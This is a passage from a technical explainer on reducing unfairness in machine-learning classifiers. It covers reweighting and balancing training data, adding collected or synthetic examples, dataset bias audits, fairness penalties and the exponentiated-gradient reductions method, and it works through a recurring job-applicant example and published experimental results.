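Copying examples has the same weakness, because repeating an example acts like giving it a whole-number weight. Undersampling avoids this by changing which examples the network has to fit. Stopping training early or penalising large parameters can also preserve some of the weights' effect by keeping the losses above zero. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues caution in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) that reweighting tends to give more variable results than subsampling and may do worse in such networks. Other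 approaches adapt the weights to each group's loss during training, or retrain only the network's last layer on balanced data.

### When balancing removes a shortcut

Balancing the data may be the wrong goal even with unlimited data and a well-behaved model. Schrouff and colleagues ask when a model trained on balanced data performs equally well regardless of how group and label are related where it is used. Their balanced distribution is the one that Kamiran and Calders's weights produce. They divide the input into features $X_Y$ connected to the label but not the group, $X_A$ connected to the group but not the label, and $X_{YA}$ connected to both. If the background of a wildlife photograph is treated as the group, $X_Y$ would be the animal's shape, $X_A$ the landscape, and $X_{YA}$ a fur colour that varies with habitat. The ideal model uses only $X_Y$.

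Balancing is certain to produce that model, and the best possible one for these populations, if two conditions hold in the original data:

$$\{X_A, X_{YA}\} \perp \{Y, X_Y\} \mid A \qquad\text{and}\qquad X_Y \perp A \mid Y.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The first condition means that the group-related features carry no further information about the label or $X_Y$ once the group is known. The second means that, among people with the same label, $X_Y$ has the same distribution in every group. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing sometimes works without them.

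The applicant example does not meet the first condition, because the strength of an application depends on both qualification and group, so it belongs to $X_{YA}$, and it predicts qualification within each group. Tasks are more likely to meet both conditions when the label causes the features and the link between group and label is accidental. In digit recognition, for example, the digit determines the shape on the page. When the features cause the label, as when the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful, the second condition usually fails.

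Schrouff and colleagues tested this by planting shortcuts in images of handwritten digits and in Amazon reviews. The digit model had to tell small numbers from large ones, and the planted attribute was red or blue noise at the top of the image. In the reviews, it was a change to the spelling of common words. They tested every model on data in which the attribute was unrelated to the label:

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
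|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits, balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Digits, balanced, with a second shortcut left unbalanced | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits, balanced, with noise colour that also depends on the digit | 0.672 | 0.000 |
| Reviews, only the labels balanced | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Reviews, labels and attribute balanced | 0.583 | 0.399 |

Balancing worked very well in the case that met the conditions, but it could not handle a second shortcut that nobody had balanced, or noise whose colour mixed up the digit and the attribute.

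Balancing improved results on the reviews, but in theory it is not the best remedy for them. A review's rating depends on its text, so selecting reviews by rating also selects certain kinds of text. This creates a link between the useful text and the planted spelling that the original data did not have. A penalty that made predictions independent of the spelling worked well on the original reviews but worse on the balanced ones, where it also removed useful information. Combining balancing with a second fairness method can therefore do harm.

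Real data rarely come with a causal diagram. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, about half of the people labelled as not male have blond hair, compared with 7% of those labelled male. Balancing hair colour and gender raised a hair-colour model's worst-group accuracy from 0.314 to 0.674, still well below its overall accuracy of 0.839. Schrouff and colleagues then used other methods as diagnostic tests. Prior training on a large image collection helped only modestly, which suggested that poor internal features weren't the main problem. A fairness penalty made the worst group much less accurate, as it had in their digit experiment when they added a second shortcut. They concluded that another attribute was probably involved, but found no strong candidate among those recorded.

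### When a group's share matters

Collecting or keeping more examples from a group may be pointless if the model learns just as well from other groups' examples. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping its total size fixed. They used coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments, and fine-tuned the last layer of a model they had already trained on similar data.

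The X-ray model did just as well on older patients when the fine-tuning data included none of them, but the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when those images were left out. None of three common explanations consistently predicted which groups benefited from a larger share of that data: that the group was rare in the earlier training, that the model already did badly on it, or that its labels were imbalanced.

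A better predictor was how far apart the model's representations $Z$ placed the groups. For people with the same label, Alloula and colleagues measured the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two groups' representations assign to any event. It is 0 if the groups look identical to the last layer and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, and two developers train last layers on data with different group shares. Then for any group $a$,

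$$|\mathrm{Acc}_1(a) - \mathrm{Acc}_2(a)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\mathrm{Acc}_1 - \mathrm{Acc}_2|,$$

provided that accuracy gives both labels equal importance, as in their experiments, or that the groups have the same base rate in the test data. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and overall accuracies one point apart, changing the group shares can change a group's accuracy by at most seven points. The bound doesn't show that well-separated groups will benefit from balance, but the experiments found a clear correlation, including when the researchers retrained whole networks.

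In two large X-ray models, the type of procedure and the camera view separated patients more than sex or ethnicity did. Balancing the data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity had very little effect. A hospital could measure how much each attribute separates patients before paying for more data.

The effects were often small, though, and distances estimated from small groups tend to be too high. The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is also weak. When the researchers trained a model to separate groups less, the distance fell by about 13% and the slope of accuracy against group share fell from 0.01 to 0.00. They also varied only how many examples each group had, whereas Kamiran and Calders's weights keep group shares the same and change the link between group and label. A model that is insensitive to one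 change may still respond to the other.

### Unbalanced mixtures that work as well

Pan and colleagues studied group shares and labels together, using a simplified model that can be solved exactly. Each example has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and each produces a feature with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The separabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how easy it is to read the label and the attribute from their features. For any training mixture, the best linear classifier gives the attribute's feature a relative weight $\tau$ and has a general lean $b$ towards one label. Its accuracy in each group is

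$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + \tau\, a\, y\, m_2 + y\, b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A positive $\tau$ helps groups in which attribute and label agree and hurts the others.

When all four groups are equally large, $\tau$ and $b$ are zero and every group has an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{m_1})$, or 0.921 for $m_1 = 2$. In this model no other mixture can beat that on a balanced test, but the best tenth of mixtures reach at least 0.918, and some match it exactly. For example, a mixture with 70% of its examples from one attribute value and 30% from the other gives the same classifier if half of the examples from each value have positive labels. The reweighted applicants, with 51% positive in both groups, are very close to this, so some of the mixtures counted as "unbalanced" here are the kind Kamiran and Calders were aiming for.

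To test the theory, Pan and colleagues trained networks on 343 mixtures for each of four datasets: artificial pictures of birds and cars, celebrity photographs, and online comments. Many unbalanced mixtures matched or slightly beat the fully balanced one. On the bird pictures, the balanced mixture gave an average group accuracy of 0.953, and the top mixtures gave 0.959 to 0.966. Picking the best of 343 single runs favours lucky runs, but the top mixtures still gave 0.954 to 0.965 when repeated with three random seeds.

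The formula also indicates which group to add examples to next. Differentiating average accuracy with respect to the mixture gives the direction of fastest improvement, which may not point towards balance. The researchers tested this direction from three lopsided starting mixtures in each dataset, which they chose because the theory predicted a large advantage there. In all 12 comparisons, following it for 15 steps gave a worst-group accuracy 1 to 12 points higher than moving towards balance did.

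They then used the method to choose a new target for oversampling the 9,000 bird pictures. The new target was 857 examples of the rarest combination instead of 6,404, so each of its 28 pictures appeared about 31 times rather than 229. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.366 to 0.541, and much of the gain may have come from repeating the pictures less.

This is one result from one artificial dataset, and the model still mislabelled nearly half of the worst group's pictures. The method needs estimates of $m_1$ and $m_2$, which Pan and colleagues obtain by first training an ordinary model and measuring its accuracy in each group. The calculations become unwieldy with many attributes. The method also relies on the assumption that a balanced test is the right test, and it maximises the average over groups, with no general guarantee for the worst one.

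### Searching for weights by trial and error

A developer can try many sets of weights instead of deriving one from theory. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) did this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best sets in each round and combines and randomly alters them to make new sets for the next. Each set had one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label. The algorithm tried 20 sets in each of 50 rounds, training random forests (collections of decision trees) with them and scoring the forests on predictive performance and fairness.

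The benefit of evolved weights across 11 datasets depended heavily on the measures used. When the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, evolved weights gave significantly better trade-offs than both equal weights and Kamiran and Calders's weights on 10 datasets. When the fairness goal was instead to keep each group's false negative rate close to the overall rate, they did so on only 2. With AUC in place of accuracy, they were significantly better than both on 7 datasets for demographic parity and 5 for false negative rates. Kamiran and Calders's weights were not significantly better than equal weights overall for either fairness measure.

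The way Saini and colleagues compared the methods somewhat favours the evolved weights. They scored each method by the range of trade-offs that its 1,000 models offered on the test data. The genetic algorithm's models used many different sets of example weights, while the other methods' models differed only in their random seeds and so covered a narrower range. A developer who deploys a single model may gain less from the evolved weights.

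New weights can also improve demographic parity by making one group worse off without helping the other. In a six-person example from Saini and colleagues, new weights cut the gap in approval rates from 75 percentage points to 25 while accuracy stayed at 67%. The model still approved no one from group A, and it rejected two more people from group B, one of whom deserved approval.

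## Adding collected or synthetic data

Reweighting adds no information about the 90 qualified members of group B, whereas data on new applicants would. More examples reduce estimation error, the random error that comes from learning about a group from only a few people. But examples from a different source may follow different patterns, which the model will also learn.

Suppose the firm wants to know what share of group B's strong applications come from qualified people. The true share is 70%. With 60 such applications, the firm's estimate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. Another firm offers 240 more. Let $n$ be the number of applications the firm already has, $m$ the number it adds, $d$ the difference between the true shares at the two firms, and $v$ the variance of a single label (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and roughly the same at both firms). The pooled estimate then has a mean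 squared error of about

$$\frac{v}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 d^2.$$

If 67% of the other firm's strong applicants are qualified, the typical error falls from 5.9 points to 3.6. If only 55% are, it rises to 12 points. The extra data stop reducing the error when the two firms differ by about 6.6 points.

### How a group's error falls with more data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the case in which new examples come from the same source as the old ones. They approximate a model's error on group $g$ by

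$$\frac{k_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{h_g}{n^{\,q_g}} + c_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from that group and $n$ is the total. A large $k_g$ means that the group depends on its own examples, a large $h_g$ means that it benefits from everyone's, and $c_g$ is the error that remains however much data of this kind the developer collects. In a linear model with a separate intercept for each group, for instance, only group B's examples help to estimate group B's intercept, but all the examples help to estimate the shared coefficients.

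They fitted this formula to five datasets by training models on many different subsets. In photographs of animals and vehicles, each group's error depended almost entirely on how many examples of that group there were, and the exponent $p_g$ was about 0.5, so four times as many examples would halve the error. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, the exponent was 0.20, so halving the error would take 32 times as many. Images of younger patients barely reduced the error for older patients, although images of older patients did reduce it for younger ones. These numbers are rough because quite different parameters can fit the same data.

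The formula can also be used to divide a fixed collection budget. If the groups have the same $k$ and the same exponent $p$, and make up shares $\gamma_g$ of the population, the mix with the lowest average error gives each group a share proportional to $\gamma_g^{1/(p+1)}$. For a population that is 70% group A and 30% group B, with $p = 1$, group B should make up about 40% of the training data. Overrepresenting the smaller group improves the average as well, because an extra example reduces error more in a group that has few examples.

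To test whether a small pilot could guide a larger collection, Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then chose the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. Over ten trials, that genre's average error was lower with this mix than with equal or population shares, and the overall error did not rise. However, the recommended mix varied widely depending on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

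### Patients from other hospitals

A hospital that has used all its own records for training must get more data from other hospitals, where the patterns may differ. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using the eICU database of intensive care patients in the United States. For each of the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patients, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400 others, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data and trained again. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital. They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, boosted decision trees (LGBM) and a neural network for sequences (an LSTM).

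Adding the same data often helped one group and hurt another. At one hospital, adding data from any source made the logistic regression more accurate overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly every source made it less accurate for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy improved overall and for white patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients, even when the extra data came from the same hospital. More data from the target hospital usually helped but was rarely the best choice.

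Tan and colleagues then tested whether three measures could identify a good source in advance: the source's effect on the group's share of the training data, the number of patients it added from that group, and how closely those patients resembled the target hospital's. They measured resemblance by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. The two sets look alike if the classifier gives the target hospital's patients a probability of about 0.5 of coming from there. None of the measures predicted the change in accuracy for any group with logistic regression or boosted trees. With the LSTM, all three predicted gains, but only for Black patients.

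Small group sizes probably explain some of these failures. At one of the 12 hospitals, 41 of 2,762 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would contain about six. A single changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and that much noise could hide a real relationship. Alloula and colleagues also found that performance for some groups is insensitive to their share of the data, so a single rule may not fit every group.

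The researchers repeated the exercise with MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources and predicting death in hospital. The effects again varied between groups, but the details are hard to trust because the urgent data contained only 17 Black and 12 Asian patients. Two of the tables are also inconsistent, with the 4.2-point drop in accuracy from adding emergency patients to the urgent ones listed for Black patients in one and for Asian patients in the other.

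### Correcting the average prediction

One quantity did track the gains. Tan and colleagues define a group's mean discrepancy as the gap between the share of its members for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it:

$$\text{Disc} = \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat y_i - y_i)\right| \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

The inequality holds because each mistake changes the predicted total by one, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel. In the original applicant example, the classifier approves 80% of group A when 60% are qualified. This discrepancy of 0.20 limits its accuracy to at most 80%, and its actual accuracy is 72%. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a classifier with no discrepancy can still be inaccurate. For example, one that approved all 280 unqualified members of group A and 140 of the qualified ones would have no discrepancy and an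 accuracy of 20%.

When adding a hospital's data reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This makes sense if the main harm from borrowed data is a wrong base rate, for example when patients at the other hospital die more often. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the source that reduces the discrepancy most. But to calculate the discrepancy, a developer has to train a model with each source and compare its predictions with real outcomes, and could then compare the accuracies directly. This makes the discrepancy more useful for explaining why a source helps or hurts than for choosing one.

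It also suggests a reason to combine new data with recalibration. The new data may help a model rank patients by risk while shifting its average prediction, and recalibration can shift the average back. The researchers used isotonic regression, which replaces scores with the outcome rates observed at those scores in a held-out sample, while keeping higher scores from mapping to lower rates. Their sample had 200 patients from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for logistic regression:

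| Added hospital | Recalibrated? | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the combination works best. That is clearly true for white patients, who gained even from the worst hospital. For the other groups, the combination raised some results and lowered others, and it made the worst case much worse for patients recorded as "Other". A sample of 200 contains few patients from a small group, so the correction may mostly have fitted the majority. The choice of hospital mattered more than recalibration, but a developer has to test every hospital to find the best one.

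### Generating the missing examples

If no suitable source exists, a developer can generate examples. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) gave an influential early demonstration in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images, on medical images, some labelled with a diagnosis and some not. They could then request specific images, such as a woman with fluid in the lungs. They generated equal numbers of images for each group while keeping each disease as common as it was in the original data. Finally, they trained a classifier on both real and generated images, tuning the proportions for each task.

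They tested the classifiers on images from other places:

- For breast cancer in tissue samples, accuracy at an unseen hospital rose by 7.7 points when they also varied the colours of the generated images.
- For chest X-rays, the average AUC over five conditions rose by 5.2% on a collection from a different institution, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.
- For skin photographs, they cut one sex to at most 100 training examples. Generated images then raised sensitivity to four high-risk conditions by 27.3% on data like the training data and by 63.5% on Australian data, where the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller.

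In the skin experiment, the diffusion model's training data included unlabelled photographs from the Australian collection, so some of the gain may have come from real images of the target population. The X-ray experiment used no such images, so its smaller gain is better evidence that generated images themselves help. Dermatologists judged only half of 488 generated skin images good enough to diagnose. Their leading diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% for real photographs.

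More recent generators allow finer control. The one in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) produces chest X-rays for a specified sex, age, race and finding. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) measures how much more a model can learn from the same training data when demographically balanced generated images are added, and examines whether generated images can be used to audit a classifier for bias.

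There is less evidence for text. Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, had a language model rewrite short sentences about people's jobs with the gender changed, then checked that the meaning and label were unchanged. A classifier trained on the original sentences had an accuracy of 96.7% and a gender gap of 7.2 points. Adding the rewritten sentences raised accuracy to 99.1% and reduced the gap to 1.9 points. Simply swapping the pronouns reduced the gap further, to 0.7 points, but lowered accuracy to 95.6%. In artificial sentences like these, the pronoun carries most of the information about gender. A real CV would also reveal gender through names, career breaks and hobbies, so the experiment is weak evidence about harder cases.

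### When the generator copies the problem

A generator of synthetic data learns what a group looks like from the original, inadequate data. *MedEqualizer* (2025) warns that generators of medical records can replicate or even amplify the biases in their training data. In the version of the applicant example with biased recruiters, the records list 240 members of group B as unqualified, but 30 of them (12.5%) are qualified people with career breaks. A generator that reproduced these records perfectly would mislabel about 125 of every 1,000 "unqualified" group B applicants it produced. The classifier would then learn from far more examples of the recruiters' prejudice.

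Even with correct labels, generated examples add new information only if the generator learned it from another source, such as unlabelled images or patterns that all groups share. A disease that looks different in a rare group is the hardest case, because patterns learned from other groups will be wrong there.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) analyses these effects for equal opportunity, allowing a different amount of generated data for each combination of group and label. As with reweighting, the mixture that best reduces the gap is not necessarily balanced. Any mismatch between generated and real data may also add bias.

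### Auditing a dataset before enlarging it

Developers can avoid some of these mistakes by first finding out what is wrong with the data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this called AEquity, which needs less than 10% of the dataset. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct examples from each group, and uses the learning curve to estimate how many examples the group requires. It then does the same for the groups combined. If the combined data are easier to learn than either group alone, they advise collecting balanced data. If the combined data are harder to learn than one of the groups, they advise concentrating on the group that needs more examples.

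Following this advice narrowed racial gaps in AUC on chest X-rays by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. A large difference between groups with the same label can also mean that the label is wrong. In a sample of 1,024 patients from the health-cost data that Obermeyer's team released, AEquity measured a clear difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the label was total cost, and no significant difference when the label was chronic conditions. AEquity would still miss a label that was equally wrong for both groups.

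Another audit tool, G-AUDIT, looks for shortcuts. It comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration and was published in *npj Digital Medicine*. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin photographs from two clinics, one specialising in patients at high risk of cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one often put a ruler in the picture, so a model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that another model gave 40% more false positives when doctors had marked the skin.

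Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the tool works. It gives every recorded attribute $A$ two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label,

$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. Among the 1,000 applicants, uncertainty about qualification is almost exactly 1 bit, and knowing the group reduces it by 0.056 bits. Detectability is how well a separate model can recover the attribute from the input. If the label causes the input, as when a disease changes an image, the tool trains this model separately for each label, so that it cannot succeed merely by recognising the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

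In 25,331 skin images, the riskiest attributes were the year and the image's original height and width:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the images, so the model must have inferred the original dimensions from other traces, probably of the camera or the clinic. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark that was about as useful to the model, then reversed its link to the label in the test data. The AUC fell by about 0.2.

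An audit limited to sex and skin colour would have missed this, but a shortcut based on another attribute can still hurt a protected group. In medical notes that Drenkow and colleagues checked for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. The obstetrics patients were all women, and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could treat these groups differently without detecting race or sex.

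*Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, checked it against hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified almost invisible planted marks. The scores cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate medical sign, so an expert has to judge each attribute. The tool also examines only recorded attributes, so it would catch an unrecorded ruler only through a related one, such as the camera. Still, the results can change what a developer collects. Adding images of harmless lesions from the specialist clinic and of cancers from the general one would weaken the shortcut, while adding more cancer images from the specialist clinic would strengthen it.

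## Putting fairness constraints into the objective

When the data are as good as they are going to get, a developer can still change what the training program minimises. Standard training pays no attention to a fairness gap, so the simplest remedy is to add the gap to the objective as a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{gap}(\theta)$$

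The number $\lambda$ sets how much extra loss is acceptable in return for a smaller gap. At $\lambda = 0.5$, shrinking the gap by ten percentage points justifies up to 0.05 more average loss. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula is standard training, and at a very large $\lambda$ the best model under the formula may be one that gives everybody the same score. Nobody can tell in advance what gap a given $\lambda$ will produce, so developers usually train with several values and compare the results. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) does not use $\lambda$. It searches over settings of a random forest and returns several models, from which a domain expert picks a compromise between accuracy and the gap in approval rates.

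That gap depends on counts of decisions. A tiny change to $\theta$ shifts every score slightly but usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the approval rates don't change. When one member of group B crosses it, that group's rate jumps by 1/300. The slope of the gap is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the program can't use it to determine which way to adjust $\theta$.

Developers usually penalise a smooth quantity instead, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. But groups with similar average scores can still have very different approval rates. After reweighing, the two groups of job applicants had average scores only 0.05 apart, while their approval rates were still 80% and 20%. A developer can get closer to the real gap by replacing each score $R$ with $1/(1+e^{-(R-0.5)/T})$, which approaches a yes-or-no decision as $T$ shrinks. At $T = 0.1$, the smoothed gap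 for the same applicants is 24 points. A smaller $T$ brings the smoothed gap closer to the real one, but it also brings back the flat slopes.

Reducing the gap that a penalty targets can widen another. Barker, Bethell and Kazakov (2025), in *Learning Fairer Representations with FairVIC*, add three penalties to a network's loss. One keeps the internal representation varied, another penalises predictions that change when the protected attribute is flipped, and the third pulls the advantaged group's predictions towards the overall average. On the census income data that Kamiran and Calders also used, the gap in positive predictions fell from 21.7 percentage points to 0.9, with accuracy dropping only from 84.4% to 82.8%. But the equalized odds gap, the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, rose from 13.3 points to 29.9. Some conflict between the two measures is unavoidable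 because the groups' base rates differ.

### The reductions method

A constraint lets the developer set the largest acceptable gap and leaves an algorithm to find the multiplier, whereas a penalty requires the developer to set $\lambda$ and accept whatever gap results. The standard algorithm, from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems, so it works with any training program that accepts weights. It also needs no smooth substitute for the gap.

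For demographic parity, the constraint is that each group's approval rate must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the overall rate:

$$\big|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = g) - P(\hat Y = 1)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every group } g$$

Each group contributes two inequalities, one setting an upper limit and one a lower limit. Equalized odds works the same way, with separate comparisons for qualified and unqualified people. Calibration doesn't fit this form because it compares people who received the same score, and the classifier determines who those people are. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, points out that a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ allows a gap of up to $2\varepsilon$ between two groups.

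Agarwal and colleagues then give every inequality $k$ a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$. If $v_k$ is the amount on the left of inequality $k$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(Q, \lambda) = \text{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(v_k(Q) - \varepsilon\big).$$

Here $Q$ is a randomised classifier, a set of ordinary classifiers with a probability for each. We want the $Q$ that minimises $L$ when the multipliers are chosen to maximise it. If $Q$ breaks a constraint, the bracket is positive and a large multiplier makes $L$ large, so the best $Q$ has to satisfy the constraints. In practice, the multipliers can sum to at most $C$.

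The algorithm repeats two steps. It first trains the best classifier for the current multipliers. Then it measures how far that classifier violates each constraint, adds the excess (times a step size $\eta$) to a running total $u_k$, and recalculates the multipliers:

$$u_k \leftarrow u_k + \eta\,(v_k - \varepsilon), \qquad \lambda_k = C\,\frac{e^{u_k}}{1 + \sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

This is the exponentiated-gradient update. Because of the exponential, constraints that stay violated quickly get most of the weight.

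The applicants show what happens in each round. Suppose the model sees an applicant's group and whether the application is strong or weak, and $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. All the multipliers start out equal and cancel, so the first classifier is the one from standard training, which approves only strong applications. Group B's approval rate is 20% against 62% overall, and the multiplier on "group B too low" grows. Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the data and $\lambda_g$ its "too high" multiplier minus its "too low" one. The algorithm adds

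$$\frac{\lambda_g}{p_g} - \sum_{j} \lambda_j$$

to the cost of approving a member of group $g$. Once the "too low" multiplier for group B reaches 0.3 (with the others cancelling), approving anyone in group B costs 0.7 less and approving anyone in group A costs 0.3 more. A mistake still costs 1. For the training program, this amounts to a new set of weights:

| | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Weight |
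|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Group A, unqualified | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Group B, qualified | −0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Group B, unqualified | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

With these weights, the best classifier approves everyone in group B. That is too many, so the multiplier falls again, and the algorithm alternates between the two classifiers until their average is nearly the best possible. At exact parity, the result uses the original classifier for a quarter of applicants and the one that approves all of group B for the rest. Both groups then have an approval rate of 80%. Mistakes rise from 262 to 370, and all 108 extra mistakes are in group B.

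Kamiran and Calders's weights changed no decisions in this example. The main advantage of this method is that it keeps changing the weights until the decisions meet the constraint. It also has to randomise, because with these inputs the only single classifiers with equal approval rates approve everyone, approve nobody, or prefer weak applications to strong ones in one of the groups. The drawback is that two members of group B with identical weak applications can get different answers by chance.

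The finished classifier doesn't formally need group membership as an input, but removing it can increase the classifier's errors. If the only input were whether an application is "strong" or "weak", the classifier could reach parity only by giving both kinds of application the same chance of approval, and it would make at least 490 mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, with logistic regression and boosted decision trees. On held-out data, it generally matched or beat the alternatives. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing often left a substantial gap, and adjusting a finished model's decisions removed the gap but sometimes reduced accuracy more. All the methods had the group as an input in these tests, so the results don't show how well Agarwal and colleagues' method works without it.

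Randomisation is awkward for large networks because the developer has to store every classifier in the mixture. *FIFA* (2022), which proposes a method for making fairness generalise better to new data, notes that developers of larger models therefore prefer a simpler variant that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps one classifier. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension. With four groups it has three, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

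Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 public code repositories that use fairness libraries and found that changes to training, mainly fairness constraints, were the most common form of mitigation. They also found that developers struggle to work out what fairness means in their own application, which can't be determined by the algorithm.

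### More than two classes

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco extend the method to tasks with several classes in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026). Each training example gets one weight per class instead of a single weight, and the classifier trains on the class with the largest positive weight. A developer can also impose demographic parity and equalized odds together, within a tolerance. They tested the extension on seven datasets, including one about wine in which the protected attribute is the type of wine.

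They report fairness improvements of up to 92% and accuracy losses of up to 14 percentage points. Both figures come from a dataset that sorts 1,994 US communities by violent crime rate, but apparently from different models. The model constrained to demographic parity reduced the gap most, to 0.038, and had an accuracy of 40%. The model constrained to equalized odds had the lowest accuracy, 33%. On some other datasets, accuracy improved.

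The 92% figure probably makes the method look better than it is. The paper describes its gaps as absolute values, but for one rival method it reports an average gap of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.72, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. Gaps in opposite directions presumably cancelled when the researchers averaged over their ten test sets. A later version of the paper constrains every class, not only the favourable one, and reports a remaining gap of 0.193 and an accuracy of 34% on the crime data.

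### What demographic parity costs

No algorithm can avoid some of the cost of demographic parity when base rates differ. Let $e_g$ be the share of group $g$ that a classifier gets wrong, $r_g$ its approval rate and $\pi_g$ its base rate. By the inequality behind Tan and colleagues' discrepancy, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its base rate:

$$e_g \ge |\pi_g - r_g|$$

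Under demographic parity, both groups have the same approval rate $r$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$e_A + e_B \;\ge\; |\pi_A - r| + |r - \pi_B| \;\ge\; |\pi_A - \pi_B|.$$

The last step holds because the distance from $\pi_A$ to $\pi_B$ through $r$ is at least the direct distance. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound for every classifier, whatever it does internally. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates.

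For the applicants, whose base rates are 60% and 30%, the error rates must add up to at least 0.30. Forcing a perfect classifier to parity at different approval rates has these minimum costs:

| Common approval rate | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 45% | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| 30% | 210 | 0 | 210 |

The two error rates add up to 0.30 in every row, but the total number of errors varies because group A is larger. An algorithm that minimises total errors therefore selects 60%, which puts all 90 errors in group B by approving 90 of its unqualified members. Whether that hurts them depends on what the algorithm is used for. An unqualified person who is hired may learn to do the job, but a person who gets a loan they can't repay is worse off.

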